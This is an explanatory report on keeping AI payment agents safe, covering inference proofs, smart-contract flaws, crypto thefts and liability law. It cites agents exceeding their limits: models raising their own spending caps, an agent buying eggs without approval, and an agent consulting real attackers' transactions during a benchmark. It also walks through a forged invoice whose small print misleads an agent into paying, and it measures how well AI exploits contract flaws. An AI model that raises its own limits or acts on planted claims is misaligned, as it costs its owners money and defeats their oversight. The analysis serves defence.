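Both kinds of proof need a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Models normally run on rounded decimals, and the result can change slightly depending on the order in which a processor adds them.

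### Proving times and model sizes

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for most uses. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token (roughly a word or part of a word) for a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites 150 seconds per token for an eight-billion-parameter model. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the preprint that gives this figure describes no experimental set-up. In June 2026, Allen and colleagues still regarded such systems as early-stage infrastructure.

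Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which Anthropic built with academic and industry collaborators. Solberg built the other, Sable, at MoonMath.ai.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen models, 32 billion parameters |
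| Speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 per second |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Processor time compared with running the model | About 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

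The two sets of figures come from different hardware and different baselines, so they don't show which system is better. FlashProve's model also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes it easier to prove than if it used all of them. Still, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve's rate is more than 5,000 times higher.

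Proofs for a frontier-size model therefore seem feasible for short texts. But an agent's instructions, tool descriptions, supplier list and invoice would easily exceed FlashProve's 1,024 tokens. Only a company that has the model's weights can produce the proofs, and Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

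Cost is less of an obstacle for the bookkeeping firm. Solberg prices a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is 0.01% of a $640 invoice but more than a fifth of the average x402 payment. If the agent handled an invoice in ten steps of 16,384 tokens each, Sable would cost around $2.75 and take about 66 minutes on one processor, which is fast enough for a bill due in 30 days but far too slow for a trade.

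The whole-number version of the model is a bigger problem because its choices can differ from the original's. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 ranks the same next token first as the original 86.3% of the time, and scores somewhat worse on a standard measure of prediction. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's version at every token. This is unsurprising given the mismatch rate of 6.8% per token that Solberg cites for one set of texts. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match completely if mismatches were independent.

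A provider that wants to prove its replies must therefore serve customers the whole-number version or accept a looser check that allows some departures from the model's top choice. That check might let a dishonest server change a digit in an amount if the model had given another digit a similar probability.

### A valid proof of a bad payment

Suppose a dishonest employee at the firm's approved paper supplier sends an invoice for $940 of toner that nobody ordered. The firm has told its agent to match every invoice to an order. The employee claims in small print on the invoice that the order system is offline and that this invoice has already been matched. The agent accepts this claim and requests the payment.

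| Evidence | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Valid | The approved software requested the payment |
| Proof of the model's output | Valid | The promised model wrote this request after reading this prompt |
| Policy check | Passed | $940 to an approved supplier is within the limits |
| Asking the storekeeper | No toner arrived | The invoice is false |

The forged invoice is part of x, and the model does produce the request when given x. The equation y = F(W, x, r) therefore holds, and the firm loses $940. A more accurate proof system wouldn't help, because the proof is already correct.

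*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), a design for proving a model's output one layer at a time, explicitly excludes attacks on the model itself, such as inputs crafted to fool it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) distinguishes proving that a model ran correctly from proving that its claims have a basis in fact, and argues that users of interactive agents need the second.

If the supplier signed its invoices, an outsider could not easily forge one. But the dishonest employee might still have access to the supplier's key, and an invoice with a genuine signature can contain a false claim about toner.

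The firm also has to know how x was produced. Separate software fetches the email, looks up the order and assembles the prompt. An attacker who controls that software could insert a fake order or leave out the instruction to check for an order, and the proof would still be valid for the altered prompt. The operator could also try several prompts and keep only the run that approved the payment, because a proof that one run took place doesn't show that it was the only one. Sable derives its random seed partly from a number the client supplies, which prevents the operator from choosing a favorable seed but not from rewording the prompt.

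### Where the proofs help

Proof of which model an agent runs makes the agent's track record more useful, because a record earned with one model is weak evidence about another. A provider could switch to a cheaper model, and the bookkeeping firm might not notice until the mistakes began. If each reply came with a proof, the firm would notice at once. Anthropic suggests a similar use for outside evaluators, who could confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

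Checking only part of the calculation may be enough for this purpose. NanoZK divides the proof by layer, or successive stage of the model's calculation. If a provider substitutes a model whose weights all differ, checking any one layer exposes the substitution. If the provider changes only one of 32 layers, checking 16 at random catches the change half the time. A provider that did this ten times, with independent checks each time, would almost certainly be caught at least once. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect repeated cheating, but it gives poor protection against a single large theft. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested sampled proofs on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but ran the largest only once.

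Proofs can also show that a policy check took place. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes a certificate that a system issues only if its record of an action, including the required checks, is complete and consistent. The paper separates the cryptographic assumptions from those about deployment, such as whether the record contains every action. This is useful because the deployment assumptions are usually much more likely to fail. If there is a 1% chance that the agent can reach the signing key by another route, a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance that the cryptography fails adds almost nothing to the risk. To prevent this, the paper proposes giving payment credentials only to the component that carries out approved actions, much as AESP does.

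The most practical use may be to prove that a payment satisfies a private policy. A supplier that knew the firm's agent could pay up to $1,000 might raise an $800 price to $990. To hide the limit, the owner signs a hash of the limit, the supplier list and a random number. For a payment of amount a to recipient r, the agent then proves that it knows values that produce this hash and satisfy

a ≤ limit and r ∈ suppliers.

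Nobody who checks the proof learns the limit or the list. This calculation is tiny compared with running a language model, so the proof should take much less computation. The agent's behaviour can still reveal the limit, since a supplier could send invoices for different amounts and see which ones the agent pays. Ten well-chosen invoices would be enough to find a whole-dollar limit between $1 and $1,024.

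*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes a prototype for proofs of this general kind, and cautions that evidence of authorisation does not show that the action was carried out. The firm would still have to check the blockchain or its bank account to see whether the money moved.

### Acharya's combined framework

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a framework, TIVA, that combines several of these methods. The agent has a registered digital identity and a credential, signed by the user, that lists what it may do. Each payment also needs an intent proof. This is either a mandate the user signed beforehand, such as permission to buy up to three units of an item at $100 each, or evidence that the payment satisfies a standing policy in a smart contract. The agent's wallet contract checks all this before it releases money. Zero-knowledge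 proofs can keep the limits private, and the wallet can also require an attestation of the agent's software.

Checking the mandate in the wallet contract improves on AP2 in one respect, because the contract can count how often the agent has used a mandate. AP2 relies mainly on the shopping agent's own software to prevent a second use. Acharya's design also lets the user revoke the agent's credential on the blockchain at any time.

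The name "intent proof" overstates what the proof shows, however, which is only that a payment matches what the user signed. Like AP2's mandates, it cannot show whether the agent chose a "good" laptop when the user wanted one. Acharya claims that an agent cannot make a payment the user did not intend or permit, but concedes that it could still act in undesirable ways within its permitted scope. The $940 toner invoice falls within that scope. If the firm used a standing policy, the agent would have a valid identity, credential and attestation, and the contract would approve the payment.

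His claim that a stolen agent key gives a thief no authority is also too strong. Under a standing policy, the wallet needs no new signature from the user, so a thief who took over the agent's computer could probably spend up to the limits. Attestation would make this harder, but it would bring back the assumptions that TEE.fail undermined. Acharya suggests requiring several enclaves to approve each transaction, which would help if an attacker compromised only one. But if the enclaves all ran the same model and read the same forged invoice, they would probably all approve the transaction.

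Acharya didn't test the framework in use. He calls his security analysis qualitative and leaves a prototype, its blockchain fees and its ease of use to future work. A prototype seems feasible because most of the components exist separately, but his paper includes no measurements of how many attacks TIVA would stop or how many honest payments it would block.

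## Whom must the user still trust?

The bookkeeping firm's limits apply whatever its agent decides, but only while several other people, devices and programs do their jobs. A trusted component is a person, device or program whose failure would void the guarantee. When the firm pays a supplier in USDC from a smart-contract wallet, it relies on most of these, and a trading agent relies on all seven:

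| Trusted component | What its failure could permit | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the policy | Payments the firm never meant to allow | A short policy, a second reader, and test payments that should fail |
| Wallet's code, and whoever can upgrade it | Theft of the whole balance, or a wallet that cannot pay | Simple code, outside audits and delayed upgrades |
| Holder of the master key | New payees, higher caps or a transfer of everything | A key kept offline, several approvers and a delay on changes |
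| Price source | Swaps at ruinous prices, or caps that no longer match their dollar value | Several independent prices, or caps in units of the token |
| Stablecoin issuer | Frozen tokens, or tokens worth less than a dollar | Small balances and more than one issuer |
| Blockchain | Delayed, blocked or reversed payments | A large network, and waiting for finality |
| User's own device | A stolen key, or approval of a disguised transaction | A separate device that shows the full transaction |

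A firm that relies on sealed hardware must also trust the chip's maker, and one that pays on delivery must trust whoever reports the delivery. Many of the failures in the table put the whole $50,000 account at risk.

The user must also trust whoever writes the policy, because an audit of the wallet's code doesn't cover the settings a customer enters. In April 2026, the crypto protocol KelpDAO lost $292 million although its audited contract code had no bug. Crypto Valley Journal's *OpenZeppelin co-founder calls all of DeFi unsafe* attributes the loss to the configuration of the bridge that moved tokens between blockchains. If the bookkeeping firm's owner enters a supplier's address incorrectly, even a bug-free wallet will allow payments to a stranger.

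### Flaws in contract code

The best-known contract failure is still that of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Its code paid out a withdrawal before it updated the investor's balance. In June 2016, an attacker used this flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. A waiting period stopped the attacker from spending it at once. A month later, most of the network adopted a change to Ethereum that let investors recover their money, while those who objected kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. A firm that loses $50,000 to a contract bug can't expect the network to make such a change.

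Flaws of this type, called reentrancy, still occur. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 541 real attacks on contracts from 2020 to 2026, 9% of which exploited reentrancy. In two of the largest thefts of 2025, attackers exploited arithmetic errors in contracts to take $223 million from the exchange Cetus and $128 million from the exchange Balancer.

Crypto thefts totaled $8.74 billion in the first ten months of 2026, according to Frances in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*. A single theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October accounted for $6.36 billion. The total does not subtract funds that were frozen or returned, which the security firm CertiK put at about $3 billion in October alone. Excluding the Binance theft, losses were about 5% lower than a year earlier, although incidents rose from 120 to 325.

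Contract flaws cause many of these incidents but a much smaller share of the losses. iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió más de 100 ataques en 3 meses* reports that the security firm Hacken counted 107 incidents in the third quarter of 2026. Of these, 71 involved smart contracts and cost $228 million out of the $1.18 billion total. Hacken attributed 77% of the losses to outside suppliers, development tools and security fixes that nobody had installed in time. These figures cover exchanges, lending programs and other large targets, so they don't measure how likely a particular firm's wallet is to fail.

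### How well AI systems find the flaws

Attackers can use AI models to look for flaws in contracts, and so can developers who want to fix them. In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited. Three models produced simulated thefts worth $4.6 million in total on contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, so they were unlikely to have memorised those attacks. Agents also found two unknown flaws in 2,849 new contracts. GPT-5's simulated revenue of $3,694 barely covered its cost of $3,476, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*.

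Models soon did much better on one test. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 71% of a set of known smart contract flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. The best models found only 45.6% of the flaws and repaired 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells audits, objected that at least four of the "high severity" flaws could not be exploited in practice. Removing only those four from a set of about 120 would hardly change the scores. OpenAI cautions that widely used contracts have had more scrutiny and may be harder to attack.

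*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that EVMbench's developers concluded that finding flaws was the main difficulty. The investment firm a16z crypto got a seemingly contradictory result when its agent tried to exploit 20 contracts with flaws in how they calculated prices. The agent identified the flaw even when it failed to exploit it, according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System*. But a16z crypto had told the agent what kind of flaw to look for, whereas EVMbench's agents had to find every serious flaw in a large body of code.

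The a16z test also shows how easily such scores can mislead. The agent first succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases, but it had looked up the real attackers' transactions, according to a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* Without access to those transactions, it succeeded in two. Prepared guidance raised the success rate to 70%, but the researchers had written it after studying the same 20 attacks.

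Huang and colleagues' tests come closer to real conditions because agents worked with deployed contracts on copies of real blockchains. The best system scored 37.5% for finding and classifying flaws. On average, it made about 44% of the original attacker's profit, at a cost of $2.39 per contract. Newer models have since appeared, so the scores probably understate what attackers can do now.

Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, argues that AI favours attackers because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. He considers all blockchain-based finance unsafe. His argument applies less strongly to a wallet that only makes USDC transfers than to a lending platform made of many connected contracts. But an attempt now costs a few dollars, so even a wallet with a small balance can be worth attacking, especially if thousands of customers use the same code.

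### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit without forging a signature. Two weeks earlier, Josselin Feist of the security firm Trail of Bits had predicted that any billion-dollar theft that year would come from "an operational security issue" rather than a smart contract (*The $1.5B Bybit Hack*, Trail of Bits, 2025).

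Bybit kept the money in a smart-contract wallet that needed approval from at least three people. They reviewed transactions on the website of the wallet's supplier, Safe{Wallet}. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the attackers took over a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the website. The altered site worked normally except when Bybit's signers used it to approve a transaction from this wallet. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own accounts, but the transaction they signed replaced the wallet's code with the attackers' code, which the attackers then used to empty the wallet. The blockchain accepted the transaction because the signatures were genuine.

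Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on their hardware device. Checking them would have been difficult. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what a device might have displayed, and both the genuine and false transactions consisted largely of unreadable codes. Bybit had also approved a similar, legitimate transaction the month before.

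Extra signers help less than one might expect. Suppose an attacker can fool each of n signers with probability p, independently, and needs k signatures. The chance of getting them is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from n. If p is 10%, a wallet that needs two of five signatures has an 8.1% chance of approving the theft. A single signer would approve it 10% of the time, so the second signature adds little protection when the attacker can try five people. Requiring three of five reduces the chance to 0.9%. At Bybit, however, the signers were not independent, because they all relied on the same website. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* accordingly warns that several signers are no guarantee if an attacker can alter what they see.

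A fixed rule might have worked where the people failed. Rivas and colleagues suggest having a separate service check each transaction against predefined policies, and using a simpler wallet that can only make transfers. The bookkeeping firm's session key already has such rules, but the owner's master key does not, so it needs the most careful handling.

Rivas and colleagues also advise designers to expect people to sign transactions they don't understand. The firm could send the owner fewer approval requests and show each one on a separate device, with the supplier's name and the amount taken directly from the transaction. Making the owner type the amount from the original order would take longer than tapping "approve", but it would force a comparison between the order and the transaction.

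Approval gives even less protection if the agent decides when to ask for it. Denton recounts in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user, a journalist. To prevent this, the payment system has to refuse a purchase until the user approves it.

### A limit is only as firm as the procedure for changing it

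Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, limited withdrawals. In April 2026, attackers gained the power to change the limits and then took about $285 million.

Any two members of Drift's five-person council could approve a change to its settings. The attackers posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited over $1 million of their own money to build trust, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. They then misled two members into signing transactions in advance. Solana transactions normally expire soon after signing, but the attackers used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely.

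Garcia reports in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026) that the council approved the transactions weeks ahead. The timeline in BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) suggests a shorter gap. Drift reorganised its council on 27 March, which invalidated the earlier approvals, and the attackers seem to have obtained new ones by 30 March. According to Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit*, the reorganisation also removed a delay, typically 24 to 72 hours, before administrative changes took effect.

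On 1 April, the attackers used the approvals to take control. They made Drift accept a worthless token as security for loans, switched to a price source they controlled and relaxed the withdrawal limits. These changes allowed them to make 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. BlockSec found no contract flaw and no stolen key.

A stolen key can have a similar effect. Check Point Research's *How an Attacker Drained $50M from a DeFi Protocol Through Role Escalation* describes an account that could both grant administrative powers and add withdrawal destinations. If different people had held these powers, one stolen key would not have been enough. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) recommends treating high-risk approvals and hiring as core security matters wherever a small group can authorise large payments.

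If the bookkeeping firm's agent can raise its own $4,000 spending cap to $50,000, the effective cap is $50,000. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial agent wallet and found that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap in at least one run. The owner should therefore keep the master key, and any account that can authorise changes, on a device the agent cannot reach.

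Delaying changes that give the agent more power also helps. Changes that reduce its power, such as lowering a cap or removing a supplier, can safely take effect at once. If a cap increase is delayed by 72 hours and the wallet immediately notifies the owner, the owner has three days to cancel a change they never intended. During the delay, the agent can spend only the old budget. If nobody reads the notification, the delay only postpones the loss.

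### Code that nobody can change, and code that somebody can

A contract that nobody can change protects its users from a dishonest developer, but it also prevents anyone from repairing a flaw. Many developers therefore use a proxy, a permanent contract that holds the money and runs code stored at another address. Whoever can change that address can point the proxy to repaired code or to a program that steals everything. The Bybit theft relied on such a change, which the wallet's own signers approved without knowing it.

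Of the 541 attacked contracts in Huang and colleagues' collection, only 153, or 28%, used an upgradeable proxy. The developers of the others generally couldn't replace the flawed code in place. The collection leaves out contracts that nobody attacked, so the figure doesn't show which kind is safer.

A repair can also cause harm by blocking legitimate transactions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, repairs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the original attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of them also allowed legitimate past transactions. The best system did both in 23.4% of cases. If the wallet's supplier automatically installed a bad repair, it might prevent the theft but also stop the firm from paying its electricity bill.

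One compromise is to publish an upgrade before it takes effect, so that users can inspect it or move their money first. The delay must be longer than the time between a user's checks plus the time needed to move the money. If a user checks every Monday and needs two days to move the money, the delay has to exceed nine days. But any flaw the upgrade fixes remains during the delay, and the published fix may reveal it to attackers.

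An emergency key that can only stop payments would help during the wait. Its holder could not steal the money, but could block all the firm's payments. The firm could also choose a wallet that the supplier can upgrade only with the owner's approval, but the owner would then have to judge code they probably can't read.

### Prices, stablecoins, networks and devices

The bookkeeping firm's USDC caps don't depend on a price source, but a trading agent's limits often do. Many programs calculate a token's price from the balances in an exchange contract, and a16z crypto explains that someone with a large temporary loan can distort that price. Price manipulation accounted for 23% of the attacks in Huang and colleagues' collection. Averaging prices over time makes manipulation harder, but the average lags behind the market, so the wallet may refuse legitimate trades after a sudden price change.

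A stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens by mistake, or fail to freeze stolen ones in time. After the Drift theft, the blockchain investigator ZachXBT complained that Circle, which issues USDC, had six hours to act while the thieves moved millions in USDC, according to Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*. Faster freezes would help victims but leave less time to check whether an accusation is true.

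Blockchains depend on the validators who maintain them. After thieves took $120 million from Tectonic, a lending program on the Cronos blockchain, the validators reversed 114 minutes of the network's history. iProUP reports that this undid transactions connected with about $111 million. The reversal helped the victims, but a supplier who had shipped goods after receiving an honest payment during those 114 minutes could have lost the money. On a large network, more validators would have to agree to a reversal.

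Even a device made to protect keys can fail. A flaw introduced into the software of Coldcard hardware wallets in 2021 made it possible to reconstruct some of their keys, and iProUP reports associated losses of $115 million. Requiring approval from two devices made by different companies would protect the firm if only one had such a flaw.

### Intermediaries as a point of control

A bank, card network, wallet provider or other intermediary is another party the user must trust, but it can also stop payments that the firm's own limits allow. Circle, for example, screens every transfer from its agent wallets for sanctions before submitting it to the blockchain.

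Denton, who works in payments operations at the Bank of England, sees a wider use for this position. Writing for Bank Underground, a blog where the Bank's staff give their personal views, he argues that AI agents may be hard to shut down because they can run on many computers in several countries. He considers payments easier to control because they are measurable and a fairly small number of institutions handle them. Those institutions already have to watch for money laundering and enforce sanctions.

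Denton suggests that regulators could require owners to register wallets that agents control, limit the purpose or value of payments, and flag unusual activity for review. In dangerous situations, they could cut off an agent's access to money. He finds these controls attractive partly because regulators could relax them if the fears proved exaggerated.

Limits enforced by banks would still apply when a careless or malicious owner sets none. They would also help if an agent escaped its owner's control but still needed a bank. However, a bank has to know which payments come from agents, and an agent that logs in with its owner's password may look like the owner.

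Agents could also use cryptocurrency to avoid banks. Denton replies that most economic activity still depends on regulated finance, and that people usually need an exchange to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. He also expects exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become points of control. His argument is plausible for an agent that pays rent or buys office paper, but less convincing for one that buys computing power from a seller who accepts cryptocurrency and never converts it.

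Concentration also attracts thieves. The exchange Bitget lost $387 million in September 2026 through a flaw in an outside supplier's security product, according to iProUP.

How much the bookkeeping firm has to trust an intermediary depends on what the intermediary can do with the firm's money. If every payment needs approval from both the firm's wallet and the intermediary, a thief who takes over the intermediary can block payments but not make them. The firm would then need another way to pay its bills. If the intermediary can approve payments alone, its failure could cost the firm everything in the account.

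## Who bears the loss when the limits do not prevent it?

Suppose the bookkeeping agent makes an in-policy mistake and pays the firm's paper supplier $900 for an invoice it already paid last month. The firm now needs recourse, a way to get money back after a wrong payment. An honest supplier would return the $900 or take it off the next bill. If the supplier refuses or has gone bankrupt, whether the firm recovers the money depends largely on how the agent paid.

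### One $900 payment on three systems

If the agent paid by card, the firm can dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card. The supplier then has to show that the firm owed it the money, and a signed mandate may help either side. If the firm wins, it gets the $900 back through a chargeback and the supplier bears the loss. If the supplier is bankrupt, its own bank usually has to pay.

A bank transfer is harder to recover. The firm's bank can ask the supplier's bank to return the money, but usually can't force it to. ACH, the network that carries most routine American bank payments, lets a sender reverse a duplicate within five banking days, but the supplier may have emptied its account by then. An owner can also have the agent schedule payments a few days ahead, which gives the owner a chance to notice a duplicate and cancel it. Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement*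 (2026), for example, lets a customer cancel a future-dated transfer to another customer's account until the night before, but not an immediate one.

If the agent paid in USDC and the transfer is final, the firm can only ask the supplier for a refund or sue.

| Payment method | Who can return the $900 without the supplier's consent? | Who bears the loss if the supplier is bankrupt? |
|---|---|---|
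| Card | The card issuer, after a successful dispute | Usually the supplier's bank |
| Bank transfer | Usually nobody, apart from a quick ACH reversal | The firm |
| USDC | Nobody | The firm |

An agent that chooses the payment method therefore also determines the owner's recourse. Banks including NatWest and Bank of America warn that shopping agents may direct people to payment methods with weaker protection, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*. A seller could encourage this by offering a 2% discount for paying in stablecoins. The owner would save $18 on the $900 but lose the right to a chargeback. The owner can prevent this by limiting the agent to cards for purchases from unfamiliar sellers.

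### When an unwanted payment counts as authorised

American law gives consumers strong protection against unauthorised payments. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* puts the usual limits on a consumer's loss at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, provided the consumer reports the problem in time. But the law can treat a payment as authorised even if the customer never wanted it.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the rule that implements it, cover electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes payments initiated by someone to whom the consumer gave a card or password. Bank of America's agreement, which follows Regulation E here, makes the customer responsible for everything such a person does,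 "even if he or she exceeds your authorization", until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions.

A customer could argue that an AI agent is not a person under Regulation E, which defines a person as a human being or an organisation. The bank would probably reply that the customer gave the password to the company that runs the agent, or that the agent was only a tool the customer used to make the payment. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq treats the question as largely settled in the bank's favour, whether the customer gave the password to a human or an AI.

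Under the exception, a customer's right to a refund can oddly depend on how an attacker takes the money, even when the loss is the same. If a malicious website steals the password from the agent's computer and the thief logs in to make a payment, the payment is unauthorised and the bank must refund a consumer who reports it promptly. If the attacker instead plants text that persuades the agent to make the payment, it probably counts as authorised because the customer willingly gave the agent the password.

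Under the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z, a credit card charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority if the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable for others to think the agent had permission. A shop that receives a valid card token from a registered shopping agent has a good argument that the agent had apparent authority, even if the cardholder privately told it not to buy anything that day.

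Regulation Z also lets consumers dispute purchases that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This right doesn't depend on who authorised the charge, so credit cards protect consumers better than other payment methods when an agent pays for them. Mondaq's analysis predicts that some customers will abuse this right by reporting purchases they simply regret as failed deliveries. In practice, the merchant bears the cost, and a merchant with too many chargebacks may lose its payment processor.

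The bookkeeping firm gets less help from these rules because it is a business. Regulation E doesn't apply to its bank account, and the dispute right in Regulation Z covers only consumer credit, so the firm depends on the card network's rules and its own card agreement. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs its wires and other commercial payment orders. It lets the bank and the firm agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a code. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the firm even if nobody at the firm authorised it, a term Bank of America's small-business customers accept.

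### Claims against the company behind the agent

If the bank doesn't have to pay, the user may have a claim against the company that provides the agent. Mondaq's analysis describes this as the main unsettled question. American statutes don't address it directly, so courts would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

Responsibility for a loss is harder to assign when the agent has not clearly breached an instruction. The analysis gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the user set, but with one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. The provider could reply that the user never asked for a longer connection.

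Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that many of these disputes will depend on which party can prove its version of events. That favours whoever keeps the records, which is usually the provider. ConsumerAffairs advises users to save their instructions, spending limits and approvals.

A user who wins a claim may still recover little. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 both limit the company's liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A firm that paid $50 a month could recover at most $600 under such a limit. This would cover two thirds of the duplicate payment, but only 5% of the $12,000 the firm could lose in ten days.

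### The EU and the UK

Under European law, who bears the loss also depends on whether the payment was authorised, but more of the burden of proof falls on the bank. The EU's second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A record that somebody used the right password doesn't necessarily prove that the customer consented. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a customer whose card or password was stolen bears at most €50 unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are similar, with a limit of £35.

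These rules help less if the customer and the bank have agreed that an agent may give consent, because the duplicate $900 payment would then probably count as authorised. A customer who shared a password against the bank's terms would also risk being found grossly negligent.

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse consumers and very small businesses for up to £85,000 when a fraudster tricks them into making a domestic bank transfer. This wouldn't cover the duplicate, because an agent's honest mistake involves no fraudster. A forged invoice that fooled only the agent would be a harder case, because the scheme assumes that the customer was deceived. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new payments regulation that requires refunds when a fraudster impersonates the customer's bank. That wouldn't cover a forged supplier invoice.

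### What banks, brokers and card companies accept

Most American financial firms that changed their terms in 2026 hold customers responsible for agents' errors. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes the new terms at JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo also disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do. Citigroup made a similar change to its user agreement, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). The rule on shared passwords in Bank of America's agreement mentions people but not agents. However, a separate notice, quoted in National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #514*, makes customers responsible for whatever follows from sharing passwords.

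| Company | Who bears the loss from an agent's error? |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | The customer, who from January 2027 authorises everything the agent does by giving it access |
| Wells Fargo | The customer, for every transaction an agent initiates from 24 November 2026 |
| Citigroup | The customer, if the customer authorised the agent's access |
| Bank of America | The customer, if the customer shared the password |
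| Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase, Webull | The customer |
| American Express | The company, for certain errors by registered agents, under a protection it has announced |

Black Enterprise notes that these terms don't automatically override federal consumer protection. A bank cannot make consumers give up their rights under Regulation E, so it would still have to refund them for a payment that is unauthorised under that rule. The new terms probably matter most where the law is unclear, such as on whether an agent is a person.

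Besides the real security risk, banks have a commercial reason to discourage agents, because keeping them out of accounts protects low-interest deposits. National Law Review cites a warning that agents could move customers' money from checking accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3–5%, and an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

Customers may also find it harder to contest a loss together. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to a Bank of America clause, in force since May, that sends almost every dispute to private arbitration and bars class actions. If one faulty model made the same $900 mistake for 10,000 customers, a class action could seek $9 million. Under the clause, each customer would have to pursue a separate claim, and few people would hire a lawyer over $900.

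The five brokers whose terms Finder reviewed all leave the risk of bad decisions with the customer. Robinhood's support staff can at least compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer if an American broker fails and assets go missing, but it doesn't cover an unwanted trade at a solvent broker. In June, a House of Representatives committee asked the Securities and Exchange Commission who is accountable when an agent makes a trade. Finder found no public reply.

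American Express has offered to bear some of the loss. Fortune (2026) reported that the company announced protection against erroneous purchases by registered agents on 14 April. *The next generation of commerce*, from American Express, requires the agent to send the company a record of what the cardholder approved. If the purchase differs from this record, the cardholder must first try to return it. The company would then cover the full charge and other reasonable costs of the error. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only card provider with such protection, although the company's own page described it as a future benefit and said full terms would follow.

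American Express's protection excludes subjective requests, such as "best" or "really nice". If an agent bought a $950 laptop for an owner who had approved at most $900, American Express could compare the two numbers and pay the claim. If the agent bought a slow laptop for $849 when the owner wanted a "good" one, the owner would probably have no claim.

### A deposit against broken promises

Hua and colleagues propose a way to compensate users without relying on the provider's goodwill. In their verifiable agent insurance, the provider deposits money against specific promises about what its agent won't do. Suppose a company that runs bookkeeping agents promises that they will never pay the same invoice number twice, and sets the compensation at $900. The process would be as follows:

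1. The provider locks a reserve in a smart contract, along with the size of the payout and hashes of the rule and its settings. It can't change the promise afterwards without registering a new one.
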